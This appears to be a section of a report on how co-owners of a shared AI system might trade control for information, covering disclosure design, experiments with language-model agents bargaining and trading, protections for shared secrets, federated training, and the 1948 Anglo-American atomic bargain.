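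### Limiting what a party knows or what it may choose

If Bob makes a decision using data that the shared system collects, Alice could influence him by limiting his choices, as with the ceiling on reserves, or by limiting what he learns from the system. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, proved that the problems of choosing these two kinds of limit are equivalent under standard assumptions, at least for rules under which a higher state never leads to a lower decision. Each problem of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind with the same solution, in which the state and the decision swap roles. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) notes that Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack established a slightly different equivalence in 2021.

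In a 2019 draft, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply the result to a regulator who controls a monopolist's prices but doesn't know its costs. Under their assumptions, the regulator should allow any price up to a cap. In the matching information problem, the best report gives the exact state when it is below a cutoff equal to that cap, and otherwise reveals only that the state is above the cutoff.

The cap should be higher if the monopolist can shut down, because shutting down destroys the whole gain from trade, while a somewhat wrong price destroys only part of it. For the same reason, Alice should probably allow Bob a higher ceiling if he could leave the partnership.

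The counterpart problem in the equivalence has different payoffs, so the two approaches aren't interchangeable for the same owners. With b = 0.1, Alice's best ceiling on Bob's reserve is 0.9. If he could choose freely and she controlled only what he learned, she should let him learn t exactly, because a blurred report would add errors without reducing his bias. The result mainly helps a designer who has solved one problem and can reuse the method on the other.

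### What AI agents do with more information

Companies may leave much of their bargaining to AI agents, which don't necessarily behave as the theory assumes. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten language models in three kinds of market. In the first, two agents exchanged goods they valued differently. In the second, a buyer and a seller bargained over one item. The third was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price, all at the same time. Every agent was told to maximise its own gain, and in the main experiments each agent faced copies of its own model.

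The researchers varied what the agents knew about each other. At the lowest level, each agent knew only its own values. Under coarse disclosure, it also learned a ranking, such as which good the other side preferred, or, in bargaining, that a mutually profitable price existed. Under full disclosure, it also learned the other side's exact values. The table shows the gains agents realised as a percentage of the maximum available.

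| Market and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Exchange of goods, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Exchange of goods, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In the auctions, full disclosure reduced the gains of nine of the ten models. The agents' prices still ranked buyers and sellers in nearly the right order, so the right pairs met. But sellers asked for more once they knew what buyers could afford, and most models' buyers offered less, so many profitable pairs failed to trade. All six combinations of different models that the researchers tried also did worse with full disclosure.

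In the exchange of goods, knowing the exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 find better trades, and both sides gained. But GPT-6 Sol already found nearly the best trades from rankings alone, and it used the exact values to push for a larger share. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and cut the first agent's by 22.5 points.

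Exact values were more useful when there was more to negotiate. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure raised realised gains for nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. In bargaining over a single item, full disclosure could make agreement more likely but the terms more lopsided. Given four messages, GPT-5.1's agents agreed 93.3 per cent of the time with full disclosure and 70 per cent with coarse. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 gives one side everything, their agreements scored 0.24 with full disclosure and 0.84 with coarse.

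Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, another copy of the model told to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which both agents could accept or reject. When the mediator had the exact values, it came close to the maximum on the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with coarse information. With less information, it did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't ask questions. The mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators, so the improvement doesn't come only from giving the information to the mediator instead of to them.

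These agents bargained over goods and prices in single encounters. None of them owned a shared system or traded control over one, and the researchers supplied every disclosed value truthfully. The disclosed values were bargaining positions, meaning how much each side would pay or accept. The reading that Bob has to sell, t, is a fact about the world that lets the system serve both owners better. The auction results are therefore a reason for Bob to be careful about revealing the least weight he would take for his readings, but they are not evidence that the system would do worse if it knew t.

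### Whether AI agents pool what they know

Owners might hope to avoid designing disclosure by letting their agents trade or talk until the facts come out. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in 4,076 small prediction markets. In each market, three agents traded a security that paid 1 if the answer to a question was yes and 0 if it was no. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, and each agent saw only some of them. Together the agents always had enough information to know the answer, and in theory rational traders should have driven the price to the correct value in every market.

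The markets came in four levels of difficulty. In the easiest, each agent saw one signal, and the security paid if at least two signals were yes. If the first agent sees a yes, it raises the price to 0.75. If the second agent also sees a yes, it infers the first agent's signal from the price and raises the price to 1.

In the hardest case, the security paid only if exactly two of the three signals were yes, and each agent saw only the other two agents' signals. All three signals were yes, so the security was worth nothing. Each agent saw two yeses and thought the security had an even chance of paying, so the first two should have left the price at 0.5. The third could still work out that the security was worthless. If the signal hidden from the third agent had been no, the second agent would have seen one yes and one no. The second would have known that the first had not seen two noes, because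 the first would then have set the price at 0. The second would have concluded that exactly two signals were yes and raised the price to 1. Since the price had stayed at 0.5, the signal hidden from the third agent had to be yes.

In the January 2026 experiments, the truth had a probability of almost 1 in the median market at the two easiest levels, 0.73 at the third and 0.5 at the hardest, no better than a coin toss. Letting agents post public comments made no detectable difference. The agents mostly kept their information to themselves, writing private notes that averaged 83.5 words and public comments that averaged 40. They also revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, apparently more out of habit than planning, since they did so even when they knew the market would run for nine rounds.

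Stronger models succeeded more often on easier markets, but not on the hardest ones. In April, Galanis ran 576 of the markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted a market as successful if its final price was within 0.1 of the truth. The success rate rose from 69.3 to 100 per cent at the second level, but at the hardest it was 16.7 per cent, compared with 18.7 for the earlier models. At the hardest level, the newer models were confidently wrong much less often and usually left the price near 0.5. Erdogan and colleagues used several later models, which might do better on this task, but didn't test them on it.

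Agents have similar trouble even when they have a common goal instead of competing ones. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent in a group gets some shared information and one private clue. Groups of language models repeat many of the failures psychologists have found in human groups, which spend more time on what everyone knows than on what only one member knows. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) reports that current agents do not reliably combine separate observations into good joint decisions.

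In all of Galanis's markets, the agents would have known the answer if each had stated its signals truthfully. Co-owners should therefore enter checkable facts directly into the shared system instead of expecting it to infer them from what the owners' agents say or do.

### Full, coarse or mediated disclosure

Full disclosure to the system works well for facts that improve its decisions for both owners, such as t. The readings should go straight from the meters to the system, on terms agreed beforehand. Full disclosure also works well for evidence about the safety of something that one owner wants regardless of the facts, but then the owners also need a registered test and a strict threshold.

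The system may not need all the detail. If Bob's meters reported t only in ten equal bands, the remaining error would average 1/1,200, compared with 1/12 if they reported nothing. The owners would keep 99 per cent of the benefit with ten bands and 94 per cent with four. Bands make sense when Bob has promised his customers privacy or fears what Alice might do with exact figures. The bands must be built into the meters, because otherwise Bob could report whichever band suited him.

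Disclosing bargaining positions only coarsely is the safer default. In the earlier example where the information cost Bob 0.1, Alice might insist on a weight of 0.43 if she knew his limit, and he might hold her to 0.24 if he knew hers. An auditor who had seen both sets of accounts could tell them only that a deal was possible. They would then have a reason to keep negotiating, but neither would know how far the other could be pushed.

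Mediation is worth the trouble when the owners have many issues to trade, such as weights, vetoes and several datasets, and would probably miss the best package on their own. The mediator could be a jointly appointed person or a separate copy of the shared system whose records neither owner can read. It needs exact figures from both sides, and the owners should keep the right to refuse its proposal. The experiment gave its mediator true values, but real owners would have the same reasons to mislead a mediator as to mislead each other. They should therefore use a mediator mainly for figures it can check, such as Bob's invoices for the meters, and bargain directly over the rest.

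## Protecting information after it is shared

Alice can take back a weight or a vote she gave Bob, but he can't make her forget what he told her in return. Economists call it expropriation when the receiver uses information for private gain at the sender's expense. Suppose Bob's readings show that power will be scarce tomorrow. The shared system needs the readings to set the reserve, but Alice could also use them to buy power before Bob does and drive up the price he pays. If he expects that, he may withhold the readings even though sharing them would help both companies' customers.

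### Why information is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow identified a paradox in the sale of information: a buyer can't tell what it is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, points out that a buyer who must decide without looking may go by the average value of similar past information, and will then make some bad purchases and miss some good ones.

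Law only partly protects information after it is shared. Arrow notes that it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to own it, that employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and that any productive use of information reveals some of it.

Inventors who disclose their work before being paid may struggle to collect. The English clockmaker John Harrison built a chronometer that let sailors find their longitude and presented it to officials to claim a public reward, but they kept changing the conditions. According to *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), he waited forty years and needed a king's help to get paid. The paper also cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many partnerships never form because the founder fears imitation.

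If Alice and Bob agree on a price before he takes his readings, she is paying for readings in general and doesn't need to see them first. This avoids the valuation problem, but she can still misuse the readings once she has them.

### Revealing a part and taking a stake

A seller with no legal protection for his idea can still get paid. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models a seller who gives away part of his idea. Buyers infer from the size of that part how much he is holding back, then bid for the rest with contracts that pay him according to how well the idea does.

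Suppose two rival companies are developing a product worth 100 to a company that succeeds alone and nothing if both succeed. Each has a 20 per cent chance by itself. The seller knows enough to raise a company's chance to 60 per cent, and he has 10 of his own money to put at risk. In equilibrium, he openly reveals enough to bring both companies to 40 per cent. The winning bidder promises him about 73.3 if it alone succeeds, and he pays it 10 otherwise. Once it has the rest of the idea, it succeeds alone with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so he expects

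0.36 × 73.3 − 0.64 × 10 = 20

A seller who knew only the 40 per cent part could make the same disclosure and pretend to know more. He would forfeit his money more often, so he would expect to get 10, the same as he could get by honestly revealing less.

The seller in the example ends up with half of the 40 he could earn if buyers already knew what his idea was worth. With only 2 at risk, he would have to reveal almost everything and expect to earn 4. With nothing at risk, he would reveal everything and earn nothing. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, find that if the law protects one part of an idea, such as a patentable component, the seller does better to sell that part first and put the proceeds at risk when he sells the rest.

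Bob could copy this by showing Alice a month of old readings and putting down a deposit. The weight he received would depend on how much the system's errors fell, and he would lose the deposit if they didn't fall. He would be in a weaker position than the seller in the model, though, because Alice is his only buyer, while two rivals bid for the seller's idea.

Anton and Yao also describe a more aggressive approach, in which the seller reveals everything to one buyer and relies on the threat of telling the buyer's competitor to get paid. This works even for a seller with almost no money, but a co-owner who tried it would probably end the partnership. A stake in the buyer's revenue makes the threat less likely. In the model of *Knowledge Disclosure, Patents, and Optimal Organization of Research and Development*, a research unit that sells its knowledge privately to one developer must hold a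 share of that developer's later revenue, because otherwise it would also sell to a competitor.

### How much a partner can safely know

A stake gives Bob a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't stop Alice from using his readings outside the shared system. *A Theory of Firm Boundaries and Knowledge Sharing* (Fadeev and Powell, 2026) studies this problem. In the model, each party knows a private fact with two equally likely values. Other parties can use the fact productively, by matching an action in a joint project to it, or expropriate it, by matching to it an action that benefits only themselves. No contract can control either kind of action.

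Suppose Bob's fact is whether power will be scarce. If Alice trades on a correct guess she gains 2, and if she trades on a wrong one she loses 3. When her chance of being right is p, she expects

2p − 3(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 0.6, so Bob can safely let her become up to 60 per cent sure. In general, the safe limit is the loss from a wrong guess divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right guess. If she would gain 1 and lose 9, the limit is 0.9, and there is no limit for a party with no means of expropriation.

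A project in the model succeeds only if every task in it succeeds. Suppose a project needs two parties to act on Bob's fact, and their limits are 0.6 and 0.9. A neutral mediator can send each party a recommendation that is right as often as that party's limit allows. If the errors were independent, the project would succeed 54 per cent of the time. The mediator does better by making the errors coincide. It draws one random number between 0 and 1 and uses it for both parties. The less trusted party gets the right recommendation if the number is below 0.6, and the more trusted party gets it if the number is below 0.9. The project then succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

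Fadeev and Powell prove that no disclosure rule can beat the lowest limit among a project's tasks, which they call its bottleneck. Telling the more trusted party more would therefore achieve nothing. Improving the project requires changing who needs to know the fact or who can misuse it, and asset ownership can change both.

The proof assumes that a successful theft destroys more value than all the projects are worth. When theft does less harm, sharing everything and accepting the theft can be better. For example, if a project is worth 10 and the limit is 0.6, restricted sharing yields 6. If theft would reduce the parties' combined payoff by only 1, full sharing yields 9.

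### Two carmakers and one plant

Fadeev and Powell illustrate the role of ownership with two carmakers developing a car together. Each has a secret engineering technique, and production needs a specialised plant that only one of them can own.

Suppose the owner builds the car alone, and either company could use a stolen technique in its other models without the plant. The owner can then apply its own technique without telling anyone, but its partner has to reveal its technique to the owner. Now suppose both companies must take part in production, so each has to learn the other's technique, but neither can exploit a stolen technique without the plant. The owner can safely tell its partner everything, because the partner can't misuse it without the plant. The partner still has to worry that the owner will misuse what it learns.

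In both cases the company without the plant holds something back, so the plant should go to the company with the higher safe limit. If the limits are 0.6 and 0.9, the project succeeds 60 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on which company owns the plant.

Fadeev and Powell describe two ways Apple has used ownership to protect information. Apple designed the iPad's chip itself because Steve Jobs did not want to teach Intel things that Intel could sell to Apple's competitors. In China, Apple shared its know-how with suppliers but owned key production machines, which limited what the suppliers could do with that know-how.

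Giving one owner more control in exchange for information can lead the other to share less. In Critch's version of the trade, Bob gains control, which tends to protect what he reveals. But Alice usually has useful information too, and she has more reason to hide it once Bob runs the system. If control instead shifts to Alice, for example in exchange for her own data, Bob will reveal less.

The risk to shared information depends on the kind of control a co-owner receives in exchange. The right to operate the system, read its logs or retrain it usually reveals information to the co-owner who holds it. A higher weight changes what the system does without necessarily revealing anything. It therefore makes sense to offer co-owners more weight in exchange for information and to leave access to the system's data out of the trade.

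### Why General Motors let Delphi go

Delphi made car parts as a division of General Motors. Other carmakers were reluctant to buy from it because they feared it would pass their designs to GM, and GM spun it off in 1999. Fadeev and Powell model the decision to spin off a supplier with one that serves two competing carmakers and is less tempted than either to steal.

If GM owns the supplier, GM's own projects always succeed, but its rival's succeed only as often as GM's safe limit allows. If the supplier is independent, it can misuse both companies' secrets, so the supplier's higher limit applies to both companies' projects. The table uses limits of 0.6 for a carmaker and 0.9 for the supplier, and sets the value of GM's own projects at 100.

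| Value of the rival's projects | Total value if GM owns the supplier | Total value if the supplier is independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 112 | 108 |
| 50 | 130 | 135 |
| 100 | 160 | 180 |

Independence is better once the rival's projects are worth more than a third of GM's. GM loses some of its own protection, so it would agree only if it shared in the gain, for instance through the price of the shares it sells. One spin-off can't test the model, since a company may have many reasons to part with a division, but the rivals' stated fear is the one in the model.

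GM could have kept the supplier if the rival's projects had not depended on decisions that only the owner could make. GM would then never have needed the rival's designs, and an internal information barrier could have kept GM from seeing those designs. Fadeev and Powell show when such a barrier is possible in principle, but do not explain how a company would enforce it.

A third party that contributes no knowledge can still be the best owner if it is the least tempted to steal. This supports having an outside host run Alice and Bob's system. However, if the host needs secrets from both owners and each blurs its own report independently, two limits of 0.9 give a success rate of only 81 per cent. A mediator who coordinates the reports can restore it to 90 per cent.

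### Separating the rights of ownership

The carmakers' problem arises because the plant carries several rights that nobody can split up. Fadeev and Powell prove that separable control rights remove the problem completely under either of two conditions:

- The parties can assign every productive decision separately, and each decision depends on only one party's information. Each party then makes the decisions that depend on what it knows, and nobody has to disclose anything.
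- Expropriation always requires an asset, and there is a separate asset for each party's information. Each party then holds the asset that others would need to misuse its own secrets.

The electricity companies would meet the first condition if each could set a reserve for its own region, but not if they had to set a single reserve using what both of them know. They would meet the second if Alice could trade power only through an account that Bob had to approve, but not if she could open another account.

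An enforceable ban on misuse would also solve the problem, no matter who owned the system. Dividing the venture's profits differently would not help, because in the model theft does not change those profits. This is a reason to doubt that giving Alice a larger share would make her trustworthy.

Control of an AI system should be easier to divide than control of a car plant. The owners could hold separate keys for running the system, reading its inputs, retraining it and copying it. Whether the division lasts would depend on the technology that enforces it.

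### Agents that inspect a secret and forget it

The agreements that Stephenson and colleagues propose rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. It can also produce an attestation, which is cryptographic proof of the program it is running. If Bob wanted to sell Alice a secret, they would proceed as follows:

1. Each of them sends an AI agent into the sealed environment, and Alice gives hers a maximum price.
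2. Bob's agent shows the whole secret to Alice's agent.
3. The agents check what it is worth and bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the environment releases the secret to Alice and the payment to Bob.
5. If either refuses, it deletes the secret and everything the agents said.

The sealed environment removes Arrow's paradox, because Alice's agent can value the secret while Alice learns nothing unless she pays. If Bob could earn 40 per cent of the secret's value by himself, the agents in the model would divide the other 60 per cent equally, so he would get 70 per cent and she would get 30. Without the sealed environment, Bob would reveal nothing, so he would get 40 per cent and Alice would get nothing.

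*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses the same idea as a commitment to forget, which software can make but people can't. It also lists ways attackers have extracted data from sealed hardware, such as measuring how long operations take or tracking which parts of memory a program uses.

Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need help from more than one. This protects the secret only while the providers would gain less from it than they would expect to lose if caught. If the secret is worth more than that expected loss, Bob should reveal only part of it.

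The agents can also make mistakes. Alice's maximum price limits how much her agent can overpay, and Bob's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. The model assumes that errors don't grow with the complexity of the secret, which is optimistic for something like a new training method.

Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that doesn't rely on trusted hardware. They establish that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But each proof takes a lot of computation, and Alice has to know which claims to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, thinks it is a forklift, and finds that he has bought an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, since rivals may work faster once they know a problem has a solution.

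Current agents may not use the protection well. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer a buyer's questions about ten inventions across 2,000 runs. Another model scored each answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

| What the selling agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not sealed | 0.30 |
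| It was sealed, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was sealed, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was sealed, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

A failed attestation made all ten models more guarded, but a successful one had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. An unproven claim about the environment was enough to raise average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest buyer could gain by lying. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried sealed negotiations in the board game Diplomacy. They expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

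The researchers simulated the attestations rather than using sealed hardware, and newer models may behave differently. Still, owners shouldn't leave it to their agents to judge whether an attestation is sound. An ordinary program could check the attestation and, only if it passed, start the negotiation with the agents instructed to disclose in full.

More fundamentally, the agreement protects Bob only if the deal fails. Once the deal goes through, Alice has the secret and can use it as she likes. Co-owners can improve the last step by running the shared system in sealed hardware too. The environment would then release Bob's readings to the system instead of to Alice and change the weights at the same moment, so neither owner would have to go first.

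### Programs that disclose on conditions

Bob might instead let a program decide whether Alice's side deserves his information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) begins with two countries close to war over territory. The first offers to divide it without knowing how strong the second's army is. If the second country is strong, it would like to prove this and get a better offer, but the first country's inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. The second country may therefore refuse the inspection and end up in a war that harms both sides.

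In their solution, programs act for the parties and can read each other's code. Each program checks whether the other would disclose its information and carry out the agreed action. If so, it discloses too; otherwise, it withholds its information and punishes the other side. Bob's program would give his readings only to a program that would use them for the reserve and never to trade against him.

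Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that this can support any feasible outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to punish it. These outcomes include the kind of efficient bargains that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. They are possible here because a program can disclose only true information and can withhold it from anyone who won't cooperate.

The programs have to avoid an endless loop in which each waits to see what the other will do. In an early solution by Moshe Tennenholtz, a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that such constructions are brittle, since a harmless difference in the code ends cooperation. Di Giovanni and Clifton's program checks how the other program behaves. With a small probability it discloses and cooperates without checking, and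 a shared random signal makes all the programs do this at the same time, so the chain of checks eventually stops. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 per cent, the gain is at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

The scheme needs proof that the code shown is the code that runs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that if both parties can switch programs undetected, programs that don't randomise can achieve only what the parties could have achieved without reading any code. Alice would then trade on the readings, and Bob would go back to withholding them.

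Reading a program could also reveal the secret stored in it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the secret in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs examine each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak something. They acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough for this scheme. The scheme is still a standard to aim for, whereas sealed hardware is already on sale.

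### Training on data without handing it over

An AI system can learn from a large dataset while the data stay with their owner. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built a language model called FlexOlmo in 2025 to show this. Each contributor starts from the same public model and trains an additional module, called an expert, on private data while the public part stays fixed. The contributor then hands over only the expert. Ai2 combines the experts into one model, and a component called a router selects which ones to use for each piece of text. Because the experts remain separate, an operator can remove one without retraining the rest.

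Ai2 tested the approach on 31 tasks. Adding the independently trained experts improved average performance by 41 per cent over the public model alone. Ai2's researchers also tried to extract training text from the combined model and recovered less than 1 per cent of the samples they attempted.

The separate experts would suit a trade of control for information, because Bob could withdraw his expert if Alice took back the weight she had promised. But if Alice can download the expert, she can keep using it after he withdraws it, so an outside host should hold it. A low extraction rate also protects a dataset less well if one leaked record would do serious harm.

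MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022, tested a different method with ten competing drug companies. The companies wanted to predict how molecules would behave in laboratory tests without showing each other their compounds. Each company trained a model on its own computers and sent encrypted updates for the part of the model that all ten shared. The platform added the updates together so that no company could see another's, then returned the improved shared part. Each company kept private the part that made predictions for its own tests.

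The companies' data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. All ten companies got better models overall, with the largest gains in predicting a drug's safety and how the body processes it. Adding more data kept helping, but by smaller amounts. This is good evidence that rivals will pool what they know when they don't have to reveal it. It doesn't show that they would give up control in return, since each company got better predictions for itself and none had to accept a joint decision.

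The method assumes that the combined updates don't reveal individual records. An attacker may still be able to test whether a particular molecule was in the training data, which could show what a competitor is working on. The risk is greater with fewer participants. If only Alice and Bob take part, Alice can subtract her update from the total and recover Bob's exactly.

### What the system's decisions give away

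Hiding the inputs isn't enough if the system's decisions reveal them. In the electricity example, the system sets a reserve of t + (1 − w)b. With b = 0.5 and equal weights, Alice can infer from a reserve of 0.85 that Bob's reading was 0.60, however well the hardware protected it. This is an extreme case of Arrow's point that using information productively reveals it.

The owners can protect readings that soon go out of date by delaying the announcement. The host could announce the reserve only after the next day's power market had closed, when Alice could no longer trade on it. If she needs to know earlier, the meters could report in ten bands, so she would learn t only to within a tenth.

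Delay doesn't protect a lasting secret, such as a better method of forecasting demand. Every forecast Alice sees is another example she can use to train an imitation, and after a few years she may not need Bob's method. He should either ask for as much as he would for selling the method outright, or insist on receiving everything he is owed before she has seen enough forecasts to copy it.

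## A veto given up for secrets: Britain and the United States, 1943 to 1950

A secret wartime agreement barred the United States from using the atomic bomb against a third country without Britain's consent. Britain gave up this right in January 1948, in a bargain that also gave it limited access to American technical information. The case is relevant because Critch's problem includes states as possible co-owners, although a bomb is very different from an AI system. Like Alice, Britain gave up control and hoped to learn what its partner knew.

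### The wartime agreement

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017), President Roosevelt suggested collaboration in August 1941, but Churchill preferred to keep the more advanced British project separate. By 1942 the American project was ahead. Michael Perrin, a senior official in the British project, warned after a visit that the Americans would "completely outstrip us" and see no reason to let Britain in. Churchill then proposed terms for working together, but Britain had less to offer than it had a year earlier.

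Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its main terms were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what share Britain could have in any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
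- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials.
- Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange information fully. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve exchanges case by case, where they helped to finish the project sooner.

The consent rule applied to both countries, but only the United States was about to have a bomb, so in practice Britain held a veto. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records Field Marshal Wilson telling the committee on 4 July 1945 that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

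Britain received less information than the agreement's wording suggests. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project and disapproved of the collaboration, gave British scientists limited roles so that none of them would see the whole design. When Britain later started its own bomb project, its chief scientist, William Penney, had to begin by combining what these scientists remembered or had noted down.

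### How the exchange stopped

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". The exchange broke down within months, as Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, explained to colleagues there in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

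American officials worried that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which was then discussing international control of atomic energy. Britain also announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack. The talks deadlocked in April 1946.

Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained to Truman that the Americans cooperated over uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less over information, which would benefit Britain. He argued that Britain had given up its atomic projects at home during the war and was entitled to help with the new ones. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him that it meant designs for plants, and that he had not signed the memorandum on that understanding.

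Later that year, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It severely restricted what American officials could tell any other country and ended most technical exchange. Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, so it passed the act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

### What the Americans wanted in 1947

The Americans reopened talks largely because they were short of uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain was accumulating far more than it could use, while the American programme did not have enough.

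The veto was the other main grievance. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* describes a November 1947 meeting at which two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, raised it with Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the veto partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. He planned to get rid of the veto, move most of Britain's ore across the Atlantic and have all three countries look for more. Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett did not achieve these aims.

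Arneson later wrote, in an annex to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950), that ending the requirement for British consent had been a "salient objective" of the talks. The Americans put this more gently to the British. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London* (1947), Lovett suggested telling the British foreign secretary that the United States wanted "some understanding about disposition of wartime agreements".

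The Americans found it harder to agree on what to offer. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) describe an argument between the department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme. Lovett, of the State Department, wanted the negotiators to be free to discuss information because he expected the British to ask for it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, would not give them a "blank check" and pointed to the limits in the McMahon Act. Edmund Gullion, also of the State Department, objected that the commission's draft gave the British no particular incentive to keep talking, let alone to give up their ore.

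The Americans decided to explore exchanging some information, but the State Department agreed not to offer a direct trade of information for ore. It also opposed making ore a condition of aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe. But Vandenberg's warning still stood, and the department hurried the talks to keep uranium out of the congressional debate on the aid.

### The bargain of January 1948

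The three governments adopted the new terms on 7 January 1948 as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee and called them a *Modus Vivendi*, or working arrangement. This form let the American government avoid asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

| Subject | Before the bargain | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the American bomb | British consent required | No consent required |
| New ore from the Belgian Congo | Equal split | All to the United States in 1948 and 1949 |
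| British ore stockpile | About 3,200 tons | Only enough for current projects, with the surplus open to American use |
| Technical information | Promised broadly, but mostly stopped since 1946 | Nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed |

Two weeks later, Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the congressional atomic energy committee that the Americans had done better in the talks than he had expected. The British delegates had arrived with orders not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile, but they went back to London midway through and returned ready to give way. Lovett said of the exchange of information, "We stand to learn more than we give."

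Lovett had a reason to make the bargain sound favourable, since he was speaking to legislators who wanted concessions from Britain. His account of the ore is credible, because Arneson confirmed that the United States consistently got most of what was available and that British stocks fell to the level of current needs. His remark about information was a prediction, and Britain may have expected the opposite.

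The bargain also benefited Britain, which kept its seats on the committee and enough ore for its own programme. Ending the Quebec Agreement freed Britain from the clause that let the American president limit its commercial use of atomic energy. It also removed an American veto over any bomb Britain might build, and Attlee had decided in 1947 to build one.

### What Britain learned

The nine areas included health and safety, the detection of distant nuclear explosions, and the design of reactors that produced usable power. None gave Britain the design of an American weapon.

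Six months later, the exchange had produced some results, according to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948). American scientists had visited England to discuss reactors, and Lilienthal was pleased with how much the British had told them. But the American defence department had not begun its work on detecting explosions. The British delegate Sir Gordon Munro called the beginnings auspicious and hoped the exchange would speed up.

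The Americans had met alone the day before. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) show that the visiting scientists had come home convinced that Britain's plutonium programme was aimed at making weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to discuss how this affected future cooperation. Lovett thought it should change nothing, since Britain had already told the State Department in March about its weapons research.

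Lovett also told the meeting that the Americans had achieved their aims on raw materials "most handsomely". The group then decided not to propose any additions to the nine areas, although it would consider a formal British request. Arneson later acknowledged that the United States had restricted information more than Britain wanted, and he blamed the McMahon Act.

### The larger trade proposed in 1949

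The ore arrangement covered only two years, and the State Department's *A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (1949) cited its approaching end as a reason to begin new talks promptly. Congress was hostile. In July, Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, noted in *Memo of Telephone Conversation* (1949) that two senators had offered to resign from the atomic energy committee. He met the committee later that month and brought an assurance from Truman about how the administration would proceed.

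Most members welcomed the assurance, but the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) shows that they still disagreed about the substance. Hickenlooper thought that the proposed sharing was illegal and that the need for ore did not justify it. Senator Eugene Millikin said the United States "held all the aces" and could get what it wanted by being firm.

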